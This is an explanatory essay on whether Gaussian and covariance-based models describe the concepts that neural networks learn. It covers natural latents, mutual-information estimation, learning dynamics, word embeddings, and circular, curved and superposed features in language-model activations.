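Gaussian models can't represent the problem. Suppose Alice thinks the views are jointly Gaussian and share N bits, while Bob agrees with her about each view separately but thinks they are independent. The divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's, averaged over hers, is then exactly N bits, so disagreeing about a million shared bits requires a million bits of divergence. In the channel example, Alice and Bob avoid this by each keeping a small probability on the other's hypothesis, which keeps the divergence to at most about 50 bits however large the channel is. A jointly Gaussian distribution can't include a second hypothesis this way, because mixing two Gaussians with different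 covariances gives a distribution that isn't Gaussian.

Wentworth and Lorell proposed a partial remedy in which each agent constructs a latent by resampling, drawing a new value of X from its distribution given Y and a new value of Y from its distribution given X. Alice's latent then usually contains the message and Bob's usually contains noise. The agents still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the channel. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell updated the post with a proof of a bound of this sort for any two distributions. The bound, which they called mediocre, grows with the number of variables.

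Another possibility is to accept only latents that stay natural as the probabilities of the hypotheses change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows that such a latent must also be natural under each hypothesis separately. This excludes both latents in the channel example, since a copy of X cannot be recovered from a random output, and a constant does not explain why the output matches X when the output is a copy. The theorem was motivated by the question of why the redness of a marker and the redness of a car are the same concept.

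Neither result fully repairs the translation theorem. In the 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader pointed out that a version for approximate agreement would be very useful, because it would imply that if a very capable AI predicts some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts for that part must roughly correspond to theirs. Wentworth replied that the theorems are not always robust when agents agree only approximately, although a version based on the lengths of computer programs is. Lorell's computer-checked proof of 2026 covers finite mixtures like the channel, but it compares stochastic and deterministic latents under one distribution, so it doesn't establish what two agents with different distributions have in common.

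### Checks before trusting a rank

Practitioners usually have only samples from a distribution, so they don't know the true amount of shared information. They can still detect when the Gaussian model is failing by comparing a linear estimate of that amount with a nonlinear one.

The linear estimate, which puts the canonical correlations into the Gaussian formula, is a good place to start. Czyż and colleagues tested nine estimators on 40 problems with known answers. The linear estimate worked best on Gaussian data, needed few samples and often stayed accurate after mild distortions. It failed on Student distributions, the spiral and a "Swiss roll", in which a single variable is curled into two coordinates.

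The best nonlinear estimator to compare it with depends on the data. A popular method based on the distances between neighbouring data points was accurate with few variables. But when each view had 25 variables and only two pairs were related, it found about 10% of the shared information. Neural networks did better on that problem. Every estimator did poorly on Student distributions, even after a transformation that shortened their tails, so a low estimate is weak evidence that heavy-tailed views share little information.

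Neural estimates also need checking. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that a network that finds less information than the linear method in Gaussian data is missing structure. Their procedure stops training early to limit overfitting, repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and extrapolates from the trend. It also gives confidence intervals and flags unreliable estimates. With 500 variables in each view, it worked with as few as 256 samples, provided a few latent variables accounted for the dependence. Estimates from InfoNCE, a common neural method, can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128. When the true information is above that limit, a gap between the neural and linear estimates may be due to the limit rather than the data.

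If the nonlinear estimate is reliably higher than the linear one, the views share something that covariances don't capture. The cause may be a trivial distortion of one variable. For example, cubing Y in a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.9 reduces the linear estimate from 1.20 bits to 0.48 without changing the shared information. Replacing each variable by its rank in the sample removes such distortions. If a gap remains, comparing the overall sizes of the two views is a quick test for a shared scale, and plotting the leading canonical variables against one another can reveal a ring.

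If the linear estimate is higher, clusters or outliers are likely. Ranks help here too. Foster and Grassberger calculated how much information a given rank correlation guarantees, whatever the original distributions. In the two-cluster example the rank correlation is 0.75, which guarantees 0.56 bits, below the true 0.99. In the outlier example, it falls from 0.99 to 0.003 if ties are broken at random.

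Rank correlations can also be low when the dependence is strong. Foster and Grassberger looked at the activity of 12,600 gene locations in human immune cells under 336 conditions. Two genes had rank correlations below 0.1 with BCL6, a gene important in cancer, but nonlinear estimates of their mutual information with BCL6 were above 0.4 bits. Plots of each gene against BCL6 suggested that the sample contained at least two populations of cells with very different properties. Neither gene had a known connection to BCL6, and Foster and Grassberger thought researchers might have overlooked a connection because the linear correlations were so small.

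It therefore helps to look for clusters and repeat the analysis inside each one before interpreting the rank of a cross-covariance. Finding groups proves little, because clustering software will divide almost any data into them. A better test is whether the correlations between the views disappear within the groups. In the two-cluster world, the correlation falls from 0.9 to zero once S is known, so the label explains the dependence. When the wheel's circle is cut into eight arcs of the true angle, one canonical correlation within an arc is still about 0.83, while the other falls to about 0.05. The arcs are therefore not separate kinds, and the two modes of the full circle come from one continuous quantity.

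## What networks learn from covariances and what they learn beyond them

A linear network trained to minimise squared error learns only from means and covariances, and it learns the modes one at a time. Nonlinear networks also tend to start with means and covariances, but later they depend on structure in their inputs that covariances don't capture.

### Why a linear network learns one mode at a time

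In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a linear network with two layers of weights. It predicts Y as W₂W₁X, and gradient descent adjusts both matrices to reduce the average squared error. For centred data, that error depends only on covariances. Two datasets with the same covariances therefore produce the same course of training, even if one is Gaussian and the other consists of clusters.

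If the inputs are white, the singular value decomposition of Σ_YX splits the task into modes. Take one mode with singular value s, and let a and b be the strengths with which the first and second layers transmit it. Gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each strength grows in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly at first. If they start equal, their product u = ab, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned, follows

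τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The mode's strength u grows exponentially at first, at a rate of 2s/τ, and levels off at u = s. Starting from u = 0.001, a mode with s = 0.9 reaches half its final strength after 3.8τ, one with s = 0.5 after 6.2τ and one with s = 0.1 after 23τ. At 5τ, the network has learned 90% of the strongest of these modes and less than 3% of the weakest.

The solution is exact only if the modes start in separate directions in the hidden layer. Small random weights don't quite meet this condition, but in simulations they gave nearly the same curves. If the hidden layer has room for only a few modes, the only stable end point keeps the strongest ones. The network then forms the same kind of nested summary as the Gaussian information bottleneck does.

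The delay between modes comes from having two layers. With one layer, a mode's weight w follows τ dw/dt = s − w, and every mode reaches half its final strength at time 0.69τ.

In *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe gives an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network has to predict each item's properties, such as whether it can fly or has petals. The first mode separates animals from plants, the second separates birds from fish, and the third separates flowers from trees. Broad categories have larger singular values in data like these, so the network learns them first.

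The strongest mode in this sense isn't always the most informative one. The singular values equal the canonical correlations only if the outputs are white too. In the earlier example of two pairs with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, whitening only the inputs gives the first pair s = 1 and the second s = 0.9. The network would learn the weakly correlated pair slightly sooner, because its output has a hundred times the variance of the other pair's, and higher-variance outputs contribute more to squared error.

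The order in which a network learns the modes also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified language model and shows that it learns all the modes at the same time under a suitably weighted squared loss. So although the covariances determine the modes, the designer's choices affect which ones a network has learned when training stops.

### How a concept comes to have one direction

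Researchers often look for a concept inside a network as a direction, and this works best if the direction is the same in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved for how such directions line up during training. Their data have two binary concepts, shape and colour. Let u_red be the network's average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue objects. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

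α = u_red · u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If α is close to 1, a classifier trained only on red objects to tell squares from circles should also work on blue ones. Yang and colleagues call this score "abstraction", a narrower use of the word than in the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The score falls below 1 if the representation contains an interaction between shape and colour. This is a component that groups red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles. It adds to one of the two differences and subtracts from the other. If the interaction has ν times the variance of the shape component, and the two components are perpendicular, then

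α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

To get an exact solution, Yang and colleagues assumed symmetrical data and an output layer that is always at its best setting for the current representation. The variance λ of each component then follows

dλ/dt = 2γcλ / (1 + γλ)²,

where c is the product of the component's strengths in the inputs and in the targets, and 1/γ is the penalty on large output weights.

At first λ grows exponentially, so if shape has the larger c it pulls far ahead of the interaction. Later λ grows only like √(ct), and the interaction partly catches up. In a typical run, α therefore rises above its final value and then falls back to

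α_∞ = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the values of ν for the raw inputs and the targets.

For example, if the interaction is half as strong as shape in the inputs and 2% as strong in the targets, the final score is 0.82. With five hidden layers instead of one, the score is 0.93, because a deeper network gives the targets more weight. Smaller starting weights don't change the final score, but they bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. A network can therefore appear to have a perfectly consistent concept just because training stopped before the score fell.

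This is a mixed result for natural abstraction. The final score depends on the data only through second-order statistics, as the Gaussian model suggests. But two learners with the same data can learn concepts that differ in consistency if one is deeper or trains for longer.

Some of the theory carries over to nonlinear networks. Very wide networks with an S-shaped nonlinearity behave much like linear ones. With ReLU, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with α = 1, but a ReLU network does so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape. As the interaction comes to dominate the inputs, the ReLU network's α approaches −1. Yang and colleagues also proved that neither nonlinearity can strengthen the alignment, meaning that α is never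 further from zero after the nonlinearity than before it.

They tested this last result on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing one nonlinearity just before the point of measurement. The score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the difference between English words and their Spanish translations. Linear classifiers generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. In small image networks, peak alignment fell with larger starting weights and final alignment rose with depth, as predicted. These experiments support the direction of the effects more than the exact formulas.

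### Covariances first, other statistics later

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that classifiers first use the mean and covariance of each class, and only later use higher-order statistics, which involve three or more variables at once. A nonlinear classifier could in principle use any statistic from the start.

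A single artificial neuron learned in three stages to separate two classes, each filling a rectangle. Its weights first pointed along the difference m between the class means. They then turned towards Σ_w⁻¹m, where Σ_w is the covariance within the classes. This is the best direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Finally, fourth-order statistics, which distinguish a rectangle from a Gaussian cloud, moved the weights towards a boundary that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the neuron came to use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function.

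For a realistic test, Refinetti and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained copies of ResNet18, an image network, on the real photographs and on three artificial substitutes, then tested every copy on real photographs. The table shows how long each copy performed as well as the one trained on real data.

| Training images | What they preserve | Steps before accuracy diverges |
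|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Samples from one generative network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Samples from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

Fifty steps cover about an eighth of the training photographs, so the Gaussian stage was short. Networks with other designs showed the same order. A ResNet18 that had already trained on a larger image collection did too, which means the order is not just a result of starting from random weights.

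In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the test by training networks only on real images and evaluating them throughout training on synthetic ones. The synthetic images matched the means and covariances of each real class but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on means and covariances should classify them well, even though people wouldn't see aeroplanes or dogs in the samples based on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the synthetic images rose early in training and then fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing, while the networks kept improving on real ones.

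They also edited real images so that one class had the mean and covariance of another. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had received. An edited aeroplane could still look like an aeroplane to a person while the network classified it as a bird.

The later fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. It shows that the right covariances are no longer enough for the network to stay accurate, but the network may still be using them. Gaussian images lack the edges and textures of photographs, and a network that has come to rely on those may fail for that reason alone.

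Language models learn in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues proved that if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the frequencies of token sequences are moments. Single-token frequencies correspond to means, and pair frequencies to second moments. They generated text from single-token and adjacent-pair frequencies and measured how well the Pythia language models predicted it. The models did best after 64 to 256 training steps, became worse until about step 1,024 and then improved again, probably because they learned to infer a text's statistics while reading it. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the finding beyond pairs, with a small transformer that learned interactions among progressively more tokens.

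Networks that generate images by removing noise also learn pairwise correlations before higher-order ones. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), they began to use higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 training steps. Even after training, the rule they use at most noise levels is close to the linear rule for a Gaussian fitted to the data, according to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025). One reason is that adding a lot of Gaussian noise to any data makes it more nearly Gaussian. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits image patches into waves and finds that networks learn to use the waves' amplitudes, which determine the pairwise correlations, before their phases, which contain the higher-order structure.

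Belrose and colleagues argue that this order occurs because higher-order terms contribute little to the loss of an untrained network, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more by learning the lower orders. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may instead learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature often happen to be describable by low-order statistics. The two explanations would predict different learning orders for a dataset whose most common patterns are of high order.

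Networks can learn to classify images without first learning how the classes differ in covariance. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes training networks on images edited so that every class has the same mean and covariance. In some cases the networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images, because the editing had added information about the class to higher-order statistics.

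These experiments support the Gaussian model less than they may seem to, because the Gaussian substitute for CIFAR-10 has a separate Gaussian for each class. It is therefore a mixture of ten clusters, and the network is trained on labels that identify each image's cluster. If a single Gaussian were fitted to all the images and labels were assigned at random, the network would have nothing to learn. So what the network learns early in training is closer to a mixture, as in the world with an elephant or a piano, than to a single joint Gaussian.

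### Word embeddings from pairs of words

Second-order statistics explain nearly everything learned by word2vec, a successful method for representing words that was introduced in 2013. Word2vec assigns each word a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that words that often occur near each other have similar embeddings. The embeddings can complete analogies. For example, adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gives a point close to "queen".

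Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial approximation and fixed how much weight each word pair receives. Training then amounts to finding embeddings whose inner products match the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The numerator is a covariance between two yes-or-no variables, one for each word's presence. If the embeddings have d dimensions, training finds the d leading eigenvectors of M. From small starting weights it finds them one at a time, along the same S-shaped curves as in a deep linear network.

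Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and scored them on a standard set of analogies.

| Method | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Computing the eigenvectors of M directly | 66.3% |
| Same method, with M replaced by log(P_ij / P_i P_j) | 8.4% |

The logarithm is close to M for most pairs. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance, M is 0.67 and the natural logarithm is 0.69. But for two words that never occur together, M is −2 and the logarithm is minus infinity, so a low-rank fit to the logarithm uses most of its capacity to fit rare pairs. The scaling of the covariances therefore matters as much as the choice to use them. Canonical correlation analysis would instead divide them by √(P_i P_j), so the modes of M are not canonical modes.

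The three leading directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. Relations such as verb tense were spread over several directions. As the embeddings gained dimensions, they first captured more of each such relation, then added mostly noise.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains analogies with a model in which each word has several binary attributes, such as royal or female, that affect which words it occurs with. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous attributes. For example, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix with this structure are sines and cosines, so the embeddings of the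 months form a circle. The same shape appears in large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the approach to nested categories, where words occur together less often the further apart they are in the hierarchy.

The months still form a circle even if one deletes every co-occurrence of two months from the data, because the use of many other words depends on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the deletion removes 144 of the 625 million co-occurrence entries, and the rest still determine the order of the months. This is good evidence for the redundancy that natural abstraction requires. Time of year is a latent that a learner can recover from many separate parts of the language, so losing any few of them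 makes little difference.

But the success of these models doesn't show that language is Gaussian. Whether a word occurs is a yes-or-no variable, and two such variables are independent if their covariance is zero, whereas two pixels with zero covariance can still be dependent. A table of covariances between words therefore records every dependence between pairs of words, including those that a linear analysis of continuous measurements would miss.

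The models leave out everything that depends on more than two words, and most of what depends on order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same counts. Each word also has only one embedding, so in lower-case text the month "May" and the verb "may" share one. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, a large language model's representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain how the model uses context to do this.

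### Are raw inputs the wrong place to look?

A defender of the linear-Gaussian model could object that most of these failures concern pixels and tokens, whereas natural abstractions are high-level quantities. A Gaussian model might describe a network's learned features well even if it describes the raw inputs badly.

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. As in the earlier coin-flip example, every covariance is zero, so a linear network learns nothing. But a hidden unit that computes x₁x₂ has a correlation of 1 with the target.

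Saxe analyses this task with a gated linear network, which has several linear pathways that switch on for different inputs. Each pathway learns from the covariances of only the examples that switch it on, not those of the whole dataset. With one pathway for each of the four input combinations, these covariances are no longer zero, and the predicted learning curve closely matches that of an ordinary ReLU network. Saxe chose the gates by hand. A ReLU network's gates change as it trains, so nobody can determine the relevant covariances from the raw data in advance.

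The objection is plausible, but it becomes trivial if any features are allowed. With one feature for every possible input, the covariances between features and targets contain the entire joint distribution, so covariances always suffice. The claim that they suffice is informative about abstraction only if the features come from a trained network and the Gaussian model predicts something it was not fitted to.

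A researcher could test the objection by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with a network's activations in place of pixels. This would mean recording the activations at some layer, fitting Gaussians to them and training the later layers on samples from those Gaussians. Refinetti and colleagues suggest building substitute datasets in other feature spaces. With pixels, training on the Gaussian substitute matched training on the real data for about 50 steps. If the match lasted for most of training at a deep layer, that would favour the defender. If it ended as early as it does with pixels, the problem would lie with the Gaussian model rather than with the choice of variables.

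If the Gaussian substitute works only with a separate Gaussian for each class, the features form clusters, and the label is a better summary than any set of canonical variables. Defending the linear-Gaussian model requires a single Gaussian that describes how the features of two views vary together. If there is one, a nonlinear estimate of the information those features share should be no higher than the linear estimate, even though the two estimates differ for the raw inputs.

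An untrained network is a necessary control because its units add up many inputs with random weights, which by itself tends to make their values more Gaussian. The comparison should also include how well the features perform on the original task, since a network could pass the test by discarding everything that isn't Gaussian.

Existing evidence gives the defender some support. Refinetti and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Kirsten Fischer and others, which found that Gaussian correlations dominate the processing in a network's internal layers, while the input layers are also sensitive to higher-order correlations. Yang and colleagues' result on nonlinearities suggests measuring features before each nonlinearity rather than after it. The weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit can be Gaussian, but the unit's output can't be, because it is never negative.

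## What shapes deep networks' representations take

Researchers have found clusters, circles and twisting curves in the activations of trained networks, as well as more features than a covariance matrix could separate, so a single Gaussian doesn't describe the activations as a whole. A Gaussian with a few main directions can still describe them usefully within a small region, and straight directions work well for many practical purposes.

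### Many small Gaussians instead of one

At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a list of numbers, the token's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of many Gaussians to activations from this model and from Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model from Google. In their mixtures, an activation in region k has the form

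x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the region's centre, z is a list of ten independent Gaussian variables, and ε is noise that is independent from one entry to the next. The ten columns of W_k give the main directions in which activations vary within the region. This is a close relative of Bach and Jordan's latent-variable model, except that it has a single view and each region has its own centre and directions.

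The researchers first clustered 4 million activations and used the cluster centres as starting values for μ_k. They then adjusted all the centres and directions together by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations. They did this at two layers of each model, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, for a total of 12 mixtures.

Some regions were narrow, while others covered broad themes such as film genres. One narrow region in Llama covered uses of the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Regions for related ideas, such as happiness and surprise, often lay near one another. As in Bach and Jordan's model, the fit determines only the subspace that a region's ten directions span, not the individual directions.

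Shafran and colleagues compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for splitting activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The mixture instead rebuilds it from a region's centre plus an offset within the region. Weighted by size, 96% of the mixture's parts made sense in context, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. These figures aren't quite comparable, because people judged the mixture's offsets by looking at neighbouring examples, while a language model judged the autoencoders' features against automatically generated descriptions.

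A benchmark of methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the continent a city is in, gives a better test. It scores each method by whether changing the directions the method picks out changes the model's answer as intended. PCA is the closest method in this comparison to a single Gaussian, because it takes its directions from one covariance matrix for all the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to learn a linear subspace. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for Gemma first and then Llama.

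| Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

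The mixture beat PCA in seven of the eight cases. Using only the centres of the regions in Gemma left the first three scores almost unchanged but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. So the region alone was enough for facts about a city, while the position of the right answer depended on variation inside a region.

The centres were also useful for steering, or changing an activation to influence what the model writes. Moving activations towards a centre gave a median score for combined relevance and fluency that was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoders for Gemma and about a third higher for Llama. Adding more regions brought no consistent gain.

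These results suggest that a Gaussian description can work locally while failing globally. They are weaker evidence that the regions themselves are Gaussian. Enough small Gaussians can approximate almost any distribution, just as enough short straight lines can approximate any curve. The experiments measured how useful the regions were, and a region can be useful even if the points inside it don't follow a bell curve. The local description is also much larger than the global one, with about 1.4 billion numbers for 32,000 regions with ten directions each, compared with about 8.4 million for a single Gaussian for Llama's activations.

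### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to tell whether a feature with several dimensions is just a combination of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift either splits it into two independent parts or shows it to be a mixture of features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. Every Gaussian with more than one dimension is reducible because its principal components are independent, so an irreducible feature is evidence against a Gaussian description.

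Real features only roughly fit these definitions, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the mutual information between the axes of a two-dimensional projection of the feature, rotated to minimize that information. It is zero for a Gaussian. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which should be low if the feature isn't a mixture.

Engels and colleagues applied both scores to 1,000 groups of similar sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They had already noticed three of the groups by eye, and on a combined score these ranked 9th (days of the week), 28th (months) and 15th (years of the 20th century). In each of the three, the points formed a circle in calendar order. For the days, the mutual information was 0.95 bits even at the best rotation. Days and months also formed circles in the larger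 model Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral 7B solved 31 about days and 125 about months. GPT-2 also has the circles but did about as well as chance, so having a shape doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

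The researchers then changed the model's internal representation of the day. They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to arbitrary positions on the disc, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed part of the way towards Tuesday, so the circle can also represent times between days.

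A covariance analysis of the activations for days alone would find the right plane, since the circle lies in one. But it would count one cyclic quantity as two, as with the painted wheel.

### Counting characters along a curve

Representations of quantities that don't repeat can also lie on curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to keep count of the characters since the last line break.

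The average activations for the 150 possible values of this count form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear fit to the activations still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so the good fit does not establish that the model stores the count along a single direction. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Deleting that part had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

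Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, while putting all the counts on a single line would make them too hard to tell apart.

A curve also makes comparison easier. The model has to compare the current count i with the line width j, and its attention heads compare activations by taking a weighted sum of products of their entries. If both numbers lay on straight lines through zero, the result would be proportional to ij, which can't single out the cases where i is close to j. If they lie on circles at angles θ_i and θ_j, the result can be cos(θ_i − θ_j), which is largest when the angles match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the result peaks when a particular number of characters remains. The operation is linear in each activation, but it can pick out a particular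 difference between i and j only because the counts lie on a curve.

### More features than dimensions

The character count uses six dimensions for one quantity. Networks can also do the reverse and store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

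A small example shows why covariances can't reveal this. Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. One feature is active at a time, each equally often, with a positive strength s. The points then lie on three spokes, and anyone who plots them can see how many features there are and where they point. But the covariance matrix is

½ E[s²] I,

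where I is the identity matrix. A round Gaussian cloud can have the same covariance matrix, and so can five or a hundred evenly spaced spokes.

The covariance matrix of activations with d dimensions has d rows, so its rank can't exceed d. Activations in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so neither PCA nor canonical correlation analysis can return more than 4,096 components from one layer, however many features it stores. The earlier example with a hundred categories had the opposite problem, because canonical correlation analysis found 99 modes for one label.

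Sparsity makes recovery possible. If two of the three features are active at once with equal strength, the point lands exactly opposite the third spoke. When each feature is active independently 1% of the time, only about 1% of the non-zero points involve more than one feature. When each is active half the time, 57% of them do, and the spokes are much harder to see. If all three features were always active with independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance, the spokes would merge into a round cloud, from which independent component analysis cannot recover the features.

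Similar conditions apply to curved features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers a shape that spans k dimensions and a sparse autoencoder whose list includes k directions spanning the same space. An ideal sparse decoder can represent the whole shape with those k directions if the reconstruction error is small and every pair of directions on the whole list has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. The proof builds on results about sparse signals from the early 2000s. A trained autoencoder may do worse than the ideal decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues also tested trained ones.

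### How sparse autoencoders divide a shape

Three possible outcomes are capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of directions represents the entire shape, like a set of coordinate axes. In shattering, separate directions respond to separate parts of the shape. In dilution, many directions respond to overlapping parts, and no small group covers the whole.

All three appeared on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. When the autoencoder could use very few directions at once, it shattered the shapes. It captured them best with about four and diluted them with more.

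Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They examined shapes for concepts such as temperature, colour, days and years. On average, reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more directions than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, gives temperature as an example. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and neither shows that they belong to a single scale.

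Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why autoencoders trained separately on the same model often find different features, since many sets of straight pieces can cover a curve equally well. If so, tests of the universality hypothesis that compare lists of features could make two networks look less alike than they are.

The features that make up a shape can be grouped back together, but not reliably. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another recovered the known shapes for temperature and colour, and also found a previously unlabelled one for measurement error in scientific writing. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked badly. Engels and colleagues had used that method, which may be one reason they found so few circles.

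In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a newer tool designed to find multidimensional features from the start, an autoencoder that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. They examined 32,000 groups in DINOv3, an image model. The average group used between two and four dimensions, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that this remained true when each group could use up to 16.

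These figures are stable ranks, meaning the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. A straight line has a stable rank of 1 and a circle has a stable rank of 2, so some of these concepts may be single quantities represented along curves. The result also covers only vision. Fel and colleagues point out that images are projections of three-dimensional scenes, which makes a small number of dimensions unsurprising.

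Superposition is also a problem for mixtures of Gaussians. A mixture treats each activation as coming from one region, so if activations are sums of several shapes, each combination of shapes may need its own region. There are 194,580 ways to choose four shapes from 48. On artificial data with superposed shapes, Fel and colleagues greatly improved the mixture method by adding their rule about groups.

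### Why straight directions often work

For many purposes, researchers don't need to know the full shape. They have found single directions for the truth of a statement, the positions of pieces in Othello and the latitude of a place. Adding a multiple of one direction to an activation often steers a model's output as intended. In the benchmark above, DAS, which looks only for a linear subspace, scored best in six of the eight cases. Even the circles and the character count lie in small linear subspaces, so linear interventions could change them.

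There is good reason to expect linear representations, because a layer multiplies activations by matrices and so can most easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. In an eight-layer image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the directions for a concept became more consistent across contexts from one layer to the next. Using only linear readouts also protects researchers from fooling themselves, because a flexible enough nonlinear readout can find almost any variable in almost any network.

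But a feature can be linear without being Gaussian. In the room with an elephant or a piano, one weighted sum identifies the object almost perfectly, although the distribution of that sum has two separate peaks. Covariances may also fail to pick out a direction that works well. On the multiple-choice task, DAS scored about 92 on both models, while PCA scored 78 and 74. Both methods use linear directions, but DAS learns them from labelled examples and PCA takes them from the covariance matrix. The benchmark didn't include canonical correlation analysis, so these scores are not decisive evidence against it.

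These experiments support the idea that networks store much of the information they learn in linear subspaces, but give much less support to the idea that a single covariance matrix is enough to find the right subspaces.

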